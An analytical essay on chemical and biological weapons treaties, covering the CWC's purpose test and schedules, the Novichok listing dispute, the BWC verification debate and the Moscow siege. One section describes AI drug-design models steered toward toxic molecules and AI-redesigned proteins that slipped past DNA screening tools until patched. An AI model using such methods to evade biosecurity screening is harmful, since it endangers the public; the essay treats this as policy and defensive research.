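The biggest difficulty is that governments must also apply the purpose test day to day. Article VI requires each government to ensure that people on its territory make, hold and use toxic chemicals only for permitted purposes, and this duty covers every toxic chemical. By Kaplow's reasoning, applying a standard that often is very expensive, so we would expect governments to neglect it. Critics said this was happening in the convention's early years.

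### The complaint that lists crowd out the purpose test

In 2000 Julian Perry Robinson of the University of Sussex told a British parliamentary committee that the OPCW's staff saw only the 29 chemicals and 14 families on the schedules, and that everything else was up to the national authorities, the offices that each party sets up to carry out the convention. Robinson considered the purpose test "absolutely vital to the future of the treaty" and thought these offices were primarily responsible for applying it.

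Daniel Feakes, a researcher who had worked at the OPCW, reviewed how countries were implementing the Chemical Weapons Convention for *The CWC Review Conference* (2002), a collection from the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR. By the end of 2001, only 111 of the 145 parties had given the OPCW information about their national authorities. Many parties had passed no law to implement the convention, let alone one that included the purpose test. A country whose law covered only scheduled chemicals could become a haven for people who wanted to make weapons from unscheduled ones. Feakes also cited a report that some governments had tried to restrict the convention to scheduled chemicals.

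But his evidence shows that governments were neglecting the lists too, which complicates the complaint. In 2000 the OPCW sent 88 countries 241 requests for clarification about their declarations, and by April 2001 it had answers to fewer than half. By March 2002 its staff had found from public sources that at least 44 countries had not declared industrial activity that they perhaps should have. Poor administration explains much of this, and a treaty without lists would probably have suffered from it at least as badly.

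The lists distorted inspections. Feakes reports that in the first years, inspectors found no Schedule 3 plant that appeared able to make Schedule 1 chemicals. They had visited only a tiny fraction of the plants that make unlisted organic chemicals, but some of the plants they visited could have made Schedule 1 chemicals, and up to 500 others might have had similar potential. Modern multipurpose plants can switch products quickly, so what a plant makes today is a weak guide to what it could make next month.

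The OPCW's staff responded by proposing that 93 of the 132 industry inspections planned for 2003 be at plants making unlisted chemicals. Some governments objected that the convention's hierarchy put Schedules 1 and 2 first. The budget that governments adopted included 60 inspections of plants making unlisted chemicals, up from 32 the year before.

### Pearson's remedy and the replies

In 2006, Graham Pearson of the University of Bradford argued in *The Importance of Implementation of the General Purpose Criterion* that the schedules reflected an older kind of arsenal. Most states that built chemical weapons had wanted them for retaliation, so they needed agents that would keep for years in storage. Saddam Hussein's Iraq, like terrorists, wanted weapons to use at a time of its own choosing, and such an attacker can use whatever poison is at hand. In 1998 a British, American and Canadian task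 force named 21 high-hazard industrial chemicals, including ammonia and chlorine, of which only three are on any schedule.

Pearson's remedy was to reuse data that environmental and health regulators were already collecting on which industrial chemicals were toxic and how much of each was on the market. The European Union required some toxicity data on a new substance once a firm marketed 10 kilograms a year, and more as the quantity rose. An international programme was assessing chemicals that countries produced in quantities above 1,000 tonnes. Pearson proposed that national authorities use these data to identify chemicals that were both dangerous and plentiful, then decide which needed secure storage or limits on access.

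This is a sensible way to make the purpose test easier to apply. It adds a long working list, which each government can revise without asking the others, to a ban that still covers chemicals not on the list. But in 2006 the toxicity data were thin. Pearson himself cites an American study which found that 43 per cent of the chemicals made or imported in the largest volumes had no basic toxicity information available to the public. Toxicity data also don't show what a buyer intends. They would help an authority notice that somebody is collecting a dangerous chemical, but police or intelligence officers would have to find out why.

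Pearson also conceded that the safety records may omit chemicals that never go on the market. A government that invents a nerve agent in secret will not register it with an environmental regulator, so his scheme is much better suited to preventing the theft of industrial poisons than to uncovering a covert state programme.

The OPCW's Scientific Advisory Board had already given the main defence of the existing arrangement in 2003. It agreed that scientific advances had greatly increased the number of unscheduled chemicals that could do serious harm. But it thought that any list would leave out some dangerous chemicals, and that states had to accept some risk to keep verification "acceptable, feasible, and affordable". This is a good argument against having the OPCW inspect everything, but a weaker one against Robinson and Pearson, who were asking national governments to do more of the work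 that the convention had assigned to them.

Later that year the convention's first review conference declared that national laws must cover all toxic chemicals, subject to the purpose test. Britain's national authority had begun to discuss the test in its annual reports, and its report for 2004 mentioned a seminar for industry and academics. Some countries have written the broad definition into their own law. Botswana Laws' *Chemical Weapons (Prohibition)* repeats the types-and-quantities condition almost word for word. Pakistan's ordinance, on the human rights website Derechos, defines toxic chemicals as broadly as the convention does, with a separate definition for scheduled chemicals.

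Feakes's figures are more than twenty years old, so they don't show how many countries still lack such a law. Copying the treaty's definition into a statute is also the easy part of the job. The statute lets a prosecutor charge someone who hoards an unlisted poison, but only after an official has noticed the hoard. The best-known applications of the purpose test to an unlisted chemical have been the OPCW's investigations of chlorine in Syria, which began after people had been gassed.

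## New nerve agents and other ways round a list

Unlike chlorine, Novichok nerve agents have no known peaceful use, but they were also missing from the schedules until 2020, mainly because the governments that knew about them kept quiet. Two poisonings in England in 2018 led states to change the schedules for the first time. A third poisoning, in Russia, soon exposed a gap in the new entries.

### Novichoks before Salisbury

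Costanzi and Koblentz (2020), in *Updating the CWC*, trace the agents to Foliant, a secret Soviet weapons programme of the Cold War. Western governments knew about them by the 1990s but did not ask for them to be added to the schedules, because they feared exposing their intelligence sources and drawing other countries' attention to a new class of nerve agent. Companies must be able to read a list to comply with it, so people looking for a weapon can also use any entry as a hint.

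Soviet chemists had begun work on the new nerve agents by the 1970s, some twenty years before the schedules existed, so they were not trying to get round them. The effect was the same as if they had been, because when the convention opened for signature in 1993, Schedule 1 covered sarin and VX but not the new agents, which were reported to be at least as toxic as VX.

Vil Mirzayanov, a chemist who had worked in the Soviet programme, later published what he said were the structures of the agents. The OPCW's Scientific Advisory Board reviewed the subject in 2011 but could not confirm any of it. Published accounts contradicted one another about what the molecules were (Kelle 2022, *Adding Novichok Nerve Agents to the CWC Annex on Chemicals*). Russia has consistently denied researching or producing the agents.

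On 4 March 2018 somebody used a Novichok against Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy, in Salisbury, England. It poisoned Skripal, his daughter and two police officers, all of whom survived. On 30 June, in nearby Amesbury, Dawn Sturgess sprayed her wrists from a discarded perfume bottle containing the same agent, and died eight days later. Britain charged three Russian intelligence officers with the Salisbury attack. Russia denied any involvement.

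The agent was not on any schedule, but it was plainly a chemical weapon under Article II. It is a toxic chemical, and murder is not a permitted purpose, so the amount in the bottle did not matter. Britain did not have to wait for an amendment to the schedules before telling the OPCW's 41-member Executive Council on 13 March, nine days after the attack, that Russia was "highly likely" to be implicated in using chemical weapons.

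Even some supporters of the convention have overlooked its purpose test. Global Affairs Canada's *Canada alarmed by Russia’s objection to banning Novichoks under Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) describes the schedules as a list of banned chemicals. If that were right, Novichoks would have been legal in 2018, and any nerve agent still missing from the schedules would be legal today. Combining a list with a purpose test makes this mistake easy because the list is much easier to remember.

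### What the missing entries cost

States already had to declare any chemical weapons and weapons factories they had, whether or not a schedule named the chemical. Britain accused Russia of having broken this duty for years. The schedules mostly add a duty to report lawful work. Before June 2020, a defence laboratory could make a few grams of a Novichok to test gas masks without declaring it as Schedule 1 production. To prove a violation, outsiders who found out would have had to show that the mask testing was an excuse. Once the agents were on Schedule 1, making them for protective work without declaring it became a violation in itself.

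Inspectors also lacked technical information. According to Kelle, when the advisory board returned to the subject in 2018, it found no verifiable data on how toxic the agents were, how doctors should treat victims or how to detect them. The OPCW's laboratories confirmed which chemical Britain had found, but they were working on samples from a known attack. An inspector on a routine visit compares samples with a database of known chemicals, and these agents were not in it. The OPCW added data on some of them after the schedules changed.

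The new entries did not require a state to declare a laboratory it had already dismantled. In April 2018, a month after the attack in Salisbury, Russia announced that it would demolish the research centre at Shikhany where, according to former Soviet scientists, the agents were first made. Costanzi and Koblentz point out that if the demolition was finished by June 2020, Russia would have nothing there to declare.

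An earlier listing probably would not have prevented the attack. A government willing to hide a weapon that the convention already bans would probably also leave it out of a declaration. Listing would mainly have helped with honest laboratories and with proving a violation if inspectors found an undeclared stock.

### How states change the schedules

The ordinary way to amend the convention is very hard to use. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention's *Article XV*, a third of the parties must support holding a special conference, a majority of all parties must vote for the amendment there, and nobody may vote against it. Every party that voted in favour then has to ratify it. For technical changes to the annexes, including all changes to the schedules, the article provides a simplified procedure:

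1. A party sends its proposal to the OPCW's director-general, who circulates it to the other parties.
2. Within 60 days of receiving it, the director-general evaluates its consequences for the convention.
3. Within 90 days of receipt, the Executive Council recommends that the parties adopt or reject it. They have 10 days to acknowledge the recommendation.
4. The parties have 90 days to object. If none does, the recommendation becomes final.
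5. If even one party objects, the Conference of the States Parties, the annual meeting of all members, decides the matter at its next session.
6. A change takes effect for every party 180 days after the director-general notifies them of its approval, unless the Council or the Conference sets another date.

An uncontested proposal can therefore become binding in about a year. No party has to ratify it, as OPCW's *Statement by the Director-General in Response to the Adoption of Two Decisions* (2019) confirms. A party that objects can delay a proposal but not veto it, because the Conference can decide questions of substance by a two-thirds majority if it cannot reach consensus.

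The procedure starts only when a party makes a formal proposal, which took seven months after Salisbury. Guatemala raised the possibility of changing the schedules on 4 April 2018. Two weeks later Russia itself suggested that the director-general draft a change, but he had no power to start the process. The United States, Canada and the Netherlands finally submitted a joint proposal in October, and Russia submitted its own at the end of November. OPCW's *Technical Change to Schedule 1(A) of the Annex on Chemicals* (2019) and OPCW's *Changes to Schedule 1 of the Annex on Chemicals* (2019), the two decisions that ended the process, give most of these dates:

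| Step | Joint proposal | Russian proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Submitted | 16 October 2018 | 29 November 2018 |
| Director-general's evaluation | 14 December 2018 | 29 January 2019 |
| Executive Council | Recommended it, 14 January 2019 | Rejected it, 25 February 2019 |
| Objection | Russia, 9 April 2019 | Burundi, 9 April 2019 |
| Revised | No | 24 September 2019 |
| Conference adopted it | 27 November 2019 | 27 November 2019 |
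| Notification to parties | 10 December 2019 | 10 December 2019 |
| Entry into force | 7 June 2020 | 7 June 2020 |

The Council made its recommendation on the joint proposal on the ninetieth day, the last one allowed. Russia formally dissociated itself from the recommendation but let it pass by consensus, then objected about a week before the objection period ended. The objection delayed the listing by about eight months, since the joint proposal would otherwise have taken effect around October 2019. The first binding entry for the agent used in Salisbury came 27 months after the attack.

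### Russia's objections and its counter-proposal

The joint proposal added two large families of Novichoks, one of which included the agent used in Salisbury. Russia complained that the proposal did not control the whole range of such agents, according to TASS, the Russian state news agency. *Russia Challenges Changes to CWC*, in Arms Control Today, reports that the Russian foreign ministry also called the proposal "clearly substandard from a scientific point of view" and described one of its chemicals as "theoretical". Russia thus objected that the families both left out dangerous chemicals and included some that might not be dangerous.

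Its counter-proposal had five parts. The first two covered the same kinds of chemicals as the joint proposal but far fewer of them, seven in total. The third was one more Novichok. The fourth was two families of carbamates, an unrelated class of nerve agents that the United States had researched during the Cold War but never made into weapons. The fifth was a group of 14 chemicals that some publications had linked to the name Novichok.

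The OPCW's staff concluded that the fifth part did not meet the criteria for Schedule 1, and the Council members could not agree on it. Because Russia had submitted the five parts as a package, the other four failed too. Russia then tried to merge its text with the joint proposal, but the three sponsors insisted on separate decisions. In September 2019, Russia dropped the 14 chemicals.

The Conference adopted both proposals by consensus two months later. An observer's account, CBW Events' *Conclusion of the general debate and the Schedule amendment decision(s)* (2019), reports that no delegation asked to speak, both texts passed with one stroke of the gavel, and the delegates applauded. At the time, they were fighting over the budget and the OPCW's power to name attackers. Agreement seems to have been easier because each side got chemicals listed that it associated with the other.

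### The poisoning of Alexei Navalny

The new entries took effect on 7 June 2020. On 20 August the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny fell ill in Russia, and he was soon being treated in a Berlin hospital. An OPCW team watched hospital staff take blood and urine samples and had two laboratories analyse them. OPCW's *Summary of the Report on Activities Carried Out* (2020) states that the samples contained traces of a nerve-agent-like chemical that resembled two of the new entries but was "not listed in the Annex on Chemicals".

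One of the two entries covered a large family from the joint proposal, and the other covered the single Novichok that Russia had added. The agent used to poison Navalny combined features of both. Four months before the poisoning, Costanzi and Koblentz had warned that the single entry left a loophole for close relatives of that chemical. They had also pointed out that the schedules omitted a related family of Novichoks, and the Navalny agent appears to belong to that family.

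There is little evidence that the poisoners chose the agent because of the schedules, although the timing makes this look like deliberate substitution. An assassin has no need to avoid chemicals on a list that triggers declarations, because the murder itself already violates the convention. The poisoners may simply have used what they had. The case shows that states can spend more than a year negotiating entries and still miss a close relative of the chemicals they are discussing. Russia had proposed a chemical of the relevant type, and the other states accepted it as a single entry without extending the entry to the chemical's relatives.

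### Listing whole families

Costanzi, a chemist, and Koblentz, a biodefence specialist, recommended extending Russia's single Novichok entry to cover its entire family. They also wanted to add the missing family and to survey known carbamate nerve agents for more to add. *Bringing “Novichok” nerve agents under control*, a James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies summary of their later work, describes the same approach for both these agents and their ingredients.

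A family entry covers every combination of the groups it allows at the open positions on a molecule, so the number of molecules grows very quickly. For the families in the joint proposal, Kelle multiplies 880 options at one position by 880 at another and by 386,760 combinations at a linked pair of positions. This gives about 300 billion possible molecules, even without some of the permitted variations, compared with seven in Russia's versions of the same two families.

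A chemist cannot escape a family entry by swapping one chemical group for another that the entry also covers. A list of individual chemicals gives much less protection, as Syria's programme illustrates. The Australia Group, a forum of 42 countries and the European Union that coordinates export controls, lists weapon ingredients one by one. Its list included the ingredient for VX but not a closely related one for two similar nerve agents. When Syria joined the convention in 2013, it declared 25 tonnes of the related ingredient. Costanzi, Koblentz and Cupitt (2023), in *Expanding the Australia Group’s chemical weapons precursors control list*, suggest that Syria may have turned to this ingredient after having trouble buying the one for VX. A family entry in the convention's Schedule 2 covered both chemicals.

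Syria's ingredient is better evidence of substitution than the Navalny case, because an export control blocks sales of the chemicals it lists and so gives buyers a reason to look for an unlisted one. The schedule entry did not stop Syria either, because Syria had not yet joined the convention.

Listing chemicals by family still leaves gaps, because a chemist can make an agent that falls outside a family by altering the framework its members share. The agent used on Navalny had a different type of branch from those in the two large families. Adding its family would close that gap, but there may be others, including among carbamates. States also did not add any ingredients for the newly listed Novichoks to the schedules. The Australia Group soon listed 24 of these ingredients individually, but they were only some of those that could be used to make the agents.

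Listing whole families can also cover too many chemicals. As Russia and other critics observed, 300 billion molecules are likely to include some of fairly low toxicity, and nobody can test them all. Even the published toxicity figures for the known Novichoks are uncertain, and some computer studies give different figures from Mirzayanov's. The convention's criteria allow states to list a chemical because it closely resembles a listed one and "can be expected to have" comparable properties, but that expectation may be wrong.

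The harm from an overly broad definition depends on whether anybody wants to use the chemicals for purposes other than weapons. The US Department of Commerce asked companies in 2019 whether the proposed entries would affect lawful business, and the advisory board reportedly found no peaceful uses for Novichoks. A broad definition therefore does little harm to industry in this case. If a family included a common medicine or pesticide, the Schedule 1 limits would be a serious burden, and the drafters would need exemptions like the one for the insecticide fonofos.

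Broad definitions are also hard for non-specialists to apply. A customs officer with only a chemical's trade name and a few minutes cannot work out whether its structure fits a family. This difficulty is the main reason the Australia Group lists chemicals individually. Costanzi and colleagues built a prototype database that converts a name or registry number into a structure and checks it against both individual entries and families within seconds. It can check only chemicals whose names or numbers it can convert, but it removes much of the practical objection to listing families.

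### Designing substitutes with AI

Software can also propose chemicals that no list-maker has considered. In *Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery* (2022), Fabio Urbina and colleagues reported an experiment at Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small American company. The company's AI model normally proposed possible medicines and avoided toxic ones, but for a conference organized by a Swiss government laboratory, the team had it favour toxicity. In less than six hours the model proposed about 40,000 molecules that scored above the team's threshold. They included VX and other known chemical weapons, as well as new molecules that the model predicted to be more toxic than known agents.

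The team did not make any of these molecules, so the toxicity figures are only predictions, and some of the molecules might have been impossible to produce or too unstable to use. The experiment is more than four years old and used a specialized model much less capable than current AI systems, but it still illustrates how easy it has become to search for candidates.

The figure of 40,000 is not enough to judge whether lists still work. A single family of nerve agents may cover millions of molecules or more, so many computer-generated candidates could already be on a schedule. The worrying candidates would be those with a new molecular framework, since no existing family would include them. The purpose test would cover such a chemical from the first day, but inspectors would have no routine reason to look for it and no reference data to identify it.

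Bruce Wittmann and colleagues (2025) studied a similar problem in biology in *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*. Companies that make DNA to order often use software to compare each order with known sequences from dangerous organisms and toxins. The researchers, led from Microsoft, tested whether AI could redesign a dangerous protein so that the software would miss it but the protein might still work. They used a computer to generate more than 70,000 variants of 72 proteins of concern, then ran the variants through four screening tools.

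The tools varied widely in how many variants they caught, and some missed a large share. Their developers then worked with the researchers to patch the tools, and the updated versions detected on average about 97 per cent of the variants that the researchers judged most likely to keep their function.

These percentages measure how well the software recognized the designs, not how many of them would have been dangerous. The researchers made none of the proteins for the study, and a protein that looks right on a computer may not work in a cell. Still, the result before the patches is a clear case of substitution, because the tools compared new sequences with known ones and AI could produce sequences different enough to pass.

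Patching the screening software was much faster than amending a treaty, because a few developers could do it without consulting 193 governments. But the software has to be patched again as design tools improve, and a higher detection rate is useful only if it doesn't give screeners more false alarms than they can handle. A DNA company can also ask who the customer is and what the order is for, so it can consider purpose when the sequence is inconclusive.

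The researchers also had to decide how much to publish, since a full account of the sequences the software missed would have helped people evade it. They left the sensitive data with the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science, a non-profit that checks applicants before giving them access. Screening firms are few enough to work with a partly confidential list, but the schedules have to be public because thousands of companies need to know what to declare.

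## The biological weapons ban: a purpose test with no list and no inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention doesn't list specific agents, so states have never had to update it when a new germ is discovered, and nobody can evade it by choosing an organism the drafters left out. It also has no inspectors and no organization like the OPCW, which makes it hard to tell whether its failures come from the broad definition or the lack of inspection.

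### Article I and the chemical definition

According to Perry Robinson (1998), in *The CWC Verification Regime*, the negotiators of the chemical treaty copied their purpose test from the biological one. They altered nearly every phrase on the way:

| Element | Biological Weapons Convention | Chemical Weapons Convention |
|---|---|---|
| Substances | "microbial or other biological agents, or toxins" | "toxic chemicals and their precursors" |
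| Harm the substance must be able to do | None stated | Death, temporary incapacitation or permanent harm to people or animals |
| Test | The type and quantity must have a peaceful "justification" | The holder must intend a permitted purpose, and the type and quantity must fit it |
| Permitted purposes | "prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes" | Peaceful and protective purposes, some military ones, and law enforcement |
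| Hardware | "designed to use such agents or toxins for hostile purposes or in armed conflict" | "specifically designed" to do harm by releasing toxic chemicals, or for use with such munitions |
| Use as a weapon | Not mentioned in Article I | Banned in Article I |

Taken literally, the biological text covers harmless organisms too, including microbes such as baker's yeast. A factory can lawfully hold tonnes of yeast because baking is a peaceful purpose. The chemical definition, by contrast, covers a harmless substance only if it is a precursor of a toxic chemical. The biological text also covers crop diseases, because it does not specify what an agent must be able to harm.

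The most important difference is that the chemical treaty has separate conditions for the holder's intention and for types and quantities. Article I of the biological treaty requires only that the type and quantity of an agent have a peaceful justification, and doesn't mention intention in connection with agents. Suppose a government keeps one vial of anthrax as seed stock for a future weapon. A vaccine laboratory might keep an identical vial, so a lawyer reading the article very literally could argue that the type and quantity are justifiable.

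Governments still generally treat the clause as a test of purpose, and Shang, Novossiolova and colleagues (2021), in *Biological and Chemical Security After COVID-19*, call it the general purpose criterion. The preamble supports this reading, since the parties were determined "to exclude completely the possibility" that anyone would use such agents as weapons. On this reading, the justification must be the holder's real one, so the vial is illegal. The wording of the chemical weapons treaty is clear on this point.

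The permitted purposes are fewer and vaguer than in the chemical treaty. "Prophylactic" purposes are those that prevent disease, such as making vaccines. Negotiators in the early 1970s took "protective" to cover things like masks, filters and detectors, but not a stock of germs kept for retaliation or deterrence. The biological treaty has no exception for riot control or for military purposes unrelated to poisoning. Brewing, pest control with bacteria and most medical research must all fall under "other peaceful purposes".

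The paragraph on hardware has no exception for protective work. It also doesn't cover factories, because a fermenter, the vat in which microbes grow, produces germs rather than delivering them. The chemical treaty, by contrast, requires states to destroy their weapons plants.

### New science without amendments

The parties meet every five years to review the convention, and they adopt a final declaration by consensus that records how they read Article I. In 1986 they declared that it covers natural and artificially created agents, including synthetic versions of toxins. In 2006 they applied it to all relevant developments in the life sciences and in other fields. These declarations are evidence of what the parties agree the text means, though they do not change it. A government that has joined the consensus would find it awkward to argue later that a laboratory-made virus falls outside the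 ban.

An amendment would be riskier because under Article XI it binds only the governments that accept it, which could leave the parties with two versions of the ban. In 1996, Iran wanted to add the word "use" to the treaty, but other governments did not want to reopen the text. The review conference instead affirmed that using agents or toxins in any way inconsistent with peaceful purposes is effectively a violation of Article I. The reasoning is that nobody can use a biological weapon without first acquiring one.

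This method has kept the definition up to date with very little effort. CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) records that in August 2026 Ambassador Frederico Duque Estrada Meyer of Brazil, who chairs the working group on strengthening the convention, drew delegates' attention to reports of AI designing viruses not previously seen in nature. Article I already covers such a virus if whoever makes it has no peaceful justification. By contrast, it took 27 months to add the Novichok agent used in Salisbury to the chemical schedules. However, listing a chemical there brings reporting requirements and inspections, while a declaration by a biological review conference does not require laboratories to report anything new.

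### The Soviet programme

The Soviet Union, one of the convention's three depositaries (the governments that keep the official text), ratified the treaty in 1975 but continued developing biological weapons. Perry Robinson notes that it built large-scale production capacity for them inside its civilian pharmaceutical and biotechnology industry. The programme employed tens of thousands of people, many at institutes run by Biopreparat, an organization whose official business was drugs and vaccines.

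In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a Soviet military facility in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The United States publicly questioned this explanation in 1980, but the treaty gave it no right to inspect the site. Article V offered consultations, and Article VI allowed a complaint to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed an institute in the Soviet biological weapons programme, defected to Britain in 1989 and described the programme. President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged it in 1992, seventeen years after the Soviet Union ratified the treaty.

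The definition covered most of the Soviet programme. No vaccine programme needs anthrax by the tonne, so the stocks failed the purpose test on quantity alone. The idle production lines are a harder case because Article I does not ban factories, though developing the agents to be made there was already a violation. Soviet officials relied on concealment rather than a gap in the wording. They relabelled weapons work as pharmaceutical research, and other governments learned the truth through an accident and a defector.

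### American biodefence projects

On 4 September 2001 the *New York Times* revealed three secret American projects. In the first, the Central Intelligence Agency built and tested copies of a Soviet germ bomblet, without live germs. In the second, a Pentagon agency assembled a small germ factory in Nevada from equipment anyone could buy, to see whether terrorists could do the same unnoticed, and ran it with harmless bacteria. The third was a plan to make a genetically modified strain of anthrax, similar to one that Russian scientists had described, and test whether the American vaccine worked against it.

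American officials said all of this was defensive and lawful. The argument for the anthrax plan is fairly strong. Article I permits protective work, a vaccine test needs only a small amount of the strain, and without a test the army might not discover that its vaccine was useless until somebody attacked. The factory is also easy to defend under the treaty's text, because the bacteria were harmless and nobody meant to use them against people.

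The bomblet is much harder to defend, because the exception for protective purposes is in the paragraph on agents, not the one on hardware. The government's best reply is that its engineers designed the copy for a test and not "for hostile purposes". Critics answered that a faithful copy of a weapon has the weapon's design, whoever builds it. The critics' reading is better, because the drafters could have written a protective exception for hardware, as they did for agents.

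Critics also objected more broadly that if Washington can justify its work by saying "we built it in order to study it", so can Moscow or Tehran, and any offensive programme could begin that way. Small-scale work on a new strain looks much the same whether the next step is a vaccine or a bomb. Biodefence researchers can reply that this resemblance is unavoidable, since they cannot prepare for a threat that nobody is allowed to examine.

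The secrecy made the dispute worse. The parties exchange annual reports, known as confidence-building measures, that cover current biodefence activities, according to Shang and colleagues. The United States had not reported these projects. A government has some reason to hide the details of its weak spots, but the United States could have disclosed that the work existed. Under the chemical treaty, a laboratory that makes any amount of a Schedule 1 agent for protective purposes has to declare the work and admit inspectors. With a similar rule for biological agents, other governments could have started with the factual question of whether the laboratory had declared its work.

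### The dispute over lists, 1995–2001

By then, governments had spent more than six years trying to give the biological treaty its own declarations and inspections. A special conference in 1994 set up the Ad Hoc Group, open to all parties, to negotiate a supplementary treaty, called a protocol. The group's mandate allowed it to consider definitions, lists of agents and threshold quantities where these were relevant to specific measures, wording that both supporters and opponents of lists could cite.

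Russia pressed hardest for the protocol to define key terms, name the agents that mattered and set threshold quantities, so that inspectors would have objective criteria. This position has some merit. An inspector can count litres and identify a bacterium, but two honest people may disagree about whether a quantity of an agent has "no justification". A state accused of breaking the treaty would also want to know what standard it was being judged by.

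Most Western governments feared that such provisions would narrow Article I. If the protocol defined biological weapons by a list, a state could claim that an unlisted or newly engineered germ was lawful. A threshold would be worse, because a limit of so many grams of anthrax would suggest that any smaller amount needed no justification, whereas the convention requires even one vial to have a peaceful purpose.

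Thresholds also suit chemicals better than germs. A state that wants five tonnes of sarin has to manufacture all of it, but a small stock of bacteria can multiply. One bacterium weighs about a trillionth of a gram. If it divided every half hour and never ran short of food, its descendants would weigh about a kilogram after 50 divisions, or 25 hours. Real fermenters are slower and messier, but a state could still keep its stock below almost any limit until shortly before it wanted a weapon.

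Lists were much less controversial for deciding who had to file a declaration. Perry Robinson quotes the draft as it stood in early 1998, with square brackets around wording still in dispute. A plant making human vaccines might have to declare itself only if its vaccines protected against "listed agents or toxins", or only if it exceeded a certain production capacity. Another bracketed clause covered plants that did not work with listed agents but whose fermenters had a minimum total capacity. Negotiators had not settled whether that minimum would be 100 or 1,000 litres. The clause was a catch-all for declarations, and it measured equipment because equipment is easier to check than what someone plans to grow in it.

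Drug and biotechnology companies complained that the protocol would impose a new type of burden on them. Perry Robinson replied that they already came under the chemical treaty, whose purpose test covers toxins and the other toxic products of biotechnology. But he accepted that there can be too much verification as well as too little, because governments have to find that they are better off inside a treaty than outside it.

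In March 2001 the group's chairman, Tibor Tóth of Hungary, offered a compromise text. It kept Article I's broad ban and added an annex listing agents and toxins, to be used for declarations and related measures. This resembled the combined structure of the chemical treaty. The group worked by consensus, but it never learned whether every government would have accepted the arrangement, because on 25 July the American negotiator, Donald Mahley, announced that the United States could not support the draft even with changes.

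The Bush administration's main objections were that the protocol would not catch cheats, that visits could expose biodefence secrets and confidential business information, and that the protocol might weaken export controls. These objections had little to do with lists. Supporters of the draft thought it would make cheating riskier even if it missed some cheats, and that a government could at least use it to demand an explanation. Six weeks later, the *New York Times* published its story about the secret projects, which showed that the United States had biodefence secrets that visits might have exposed. In December the United States proposed ending the group's mandate, and the review conference then under way adjourned for a year.

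### Missing lists and missing inspectors

The Soviet programme is the best evidence that the ban's lack of inspectors did more harm than its lack of a list. The programme worked on anthrax, plague and smallpox, all of which any sensible list would have included. Without inspectors, Soviet officials would have made false declarations about the listed agents. The purpose test did not cause the failure either, since the chemical weapons treaty combines much the same test with inspections.

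However, inspectors would have needed a way to decide where to go, because breweries, hospitals and vaccine plants all grow or keep microbes. A list of agents is one way to narrow the search. In the 1998 draft, negotiators also had other criteria, such as fermenter volume and vaccine production. Drafters can therefore base declarations on activities and equipment and avoid most of the argument about which germs to name.

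Even powerful inspectors can miss a great deal. After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council gave its inspectors far more access to Iraq than any protocol would have allowed, but Perry Robinson describes how Iraqi authorities hid an ambitious biological weapons programme from them. Iraq did not admit to making such weapons until 1995. The inspectors took four years to uncover the programme, even in a defeated country, though the convention's own procedures failed to uncover the Soviet Union's.

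The treaty failed differently with the American projects. Once the newspaper had published its account, the central facts were fairly clear, and the argument was about what Article I allows. Inspectors could have confirmed that the bacteria in Nevada were harmless, but they couldn't have decided whether copying a bomblet counts as protective. The treaty needed clearer rules for defensive work, such as a duty to declare certain agents and test devices, or a body with the authority to interpret the text.

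### The working group in 2026

Disagreement over verification continued for two decades after the protocol failed. In 2021 the United States itself proposed a new working group, a change that CBW Events considered significant, and the 2022 review conference created one. The group covers seven topics, including compliance and verification, and decides by consensus. The decision creating it left the Ad Hoc Group's 1994 mandate formally in place, including its wording on lists and thresholds.

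The chair's October draft, *Draft final report of the Working Group* (BWC Working Group, 2025), would have the parties set up another group to develop a verification system. That group would consider mandatory declarations, on-site and off-site checks, investigations of suspected violations and possibly a permanent organization. It would report to the review conference after next, due in 2032. The draft contains no list of agents. It recommends that states try out verification measures voluntarily with industry, which would produce at least some evidence about what inspectors can find.

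The old argument about scope returned in August 2026, when delegates debated what the future group could discuss. A Dutch diplomat proposed three items that follow the structure of Article I, and the meeting accepted them. According to an automatic United Nations transcript, he described them as covering prohibited activities, agents and toxins "including quantities", and equipment and means of delivery. He said he had tried not to prescribe too much. The compromise therefore lets experts discuss quantities without committing anyone to a threshold, much as the 1994 mandate did.

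By the end of that session, delegates had formally or informally agreed on 93.5 per cent of the draft, according to CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026), but the agreed paragraphs bind nobody until the whole report passes. Iran and Russia had raised objections in recent sessions, and the United States questioned the references to "legally-binding" measures. Controls on the transfer of biological materials and technology also remained deeply contested, according to Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026). Some governments want easier access for peaceful work, while others insist on their right to refuse exports that might contribute to a weapon.

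The group has five working days left, from 7 to 11 December 2026, before it reports to the review conference of 2027. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who presided over the 2022 conference, told delegates in August that he was still optimistic. He also warned that without an agreement the process "risks imploding" and they would be back where they were in 2021. Some delegates have begun to wonder privately whether another forum would serve them better, and CBW Events suggests the Geneva Protocol of 1925 as the obvious candidate.

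## Disputes over permitted purposes, and how purpose is proved

The Chemical Weapons Convention has inspectors, which the biological treaty lacks, but they can find a chemical without learning what a government intends to do with it. A government that wants to use a poison can therefore still claim a permitted purpose. Of the four groups of permitted purposes, law enforcement is probably the easiest to stretch, because it allows officials to use toxic chemicals on people without their consent. Much of the argument about its limits concerns a siege in Moscow.

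### The Moscow theatre siege

On the evening of 23 October 2002, 53 armed attackers took 979 people hostage in the Dubrovka theatre. Before dawn on 26 October, the Russian authorities pumped an aerosol into the building to put everyone inside to sleep. Some attackers were in places where the aerosol was thin and others had brought gas masks, so they could shoot at the rescuers. According to *Fentanyl and its derivatives*, a review of this family of drugs, 130 hostages died, 125 of them from the aerosol. Nobody warned the medical teams about the aerosol beforehand or told them what it was once they learned of it.

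Four days later the health minister, Yuri Shevchenko, confirmed that the spray contained derivatives of fentanyl, a powerful opioid painkiller. The government did not give the exact composition. It argued that the convention did not prohibit the compounds because they were not lethal, according to *The Blurred Lines Between New Psychoactive Substances and Potential Chemical Weapons*. In 2012 a British defence laboratory reported that samples from the siege contained two such derivatives, carfentanil and remifentanil.

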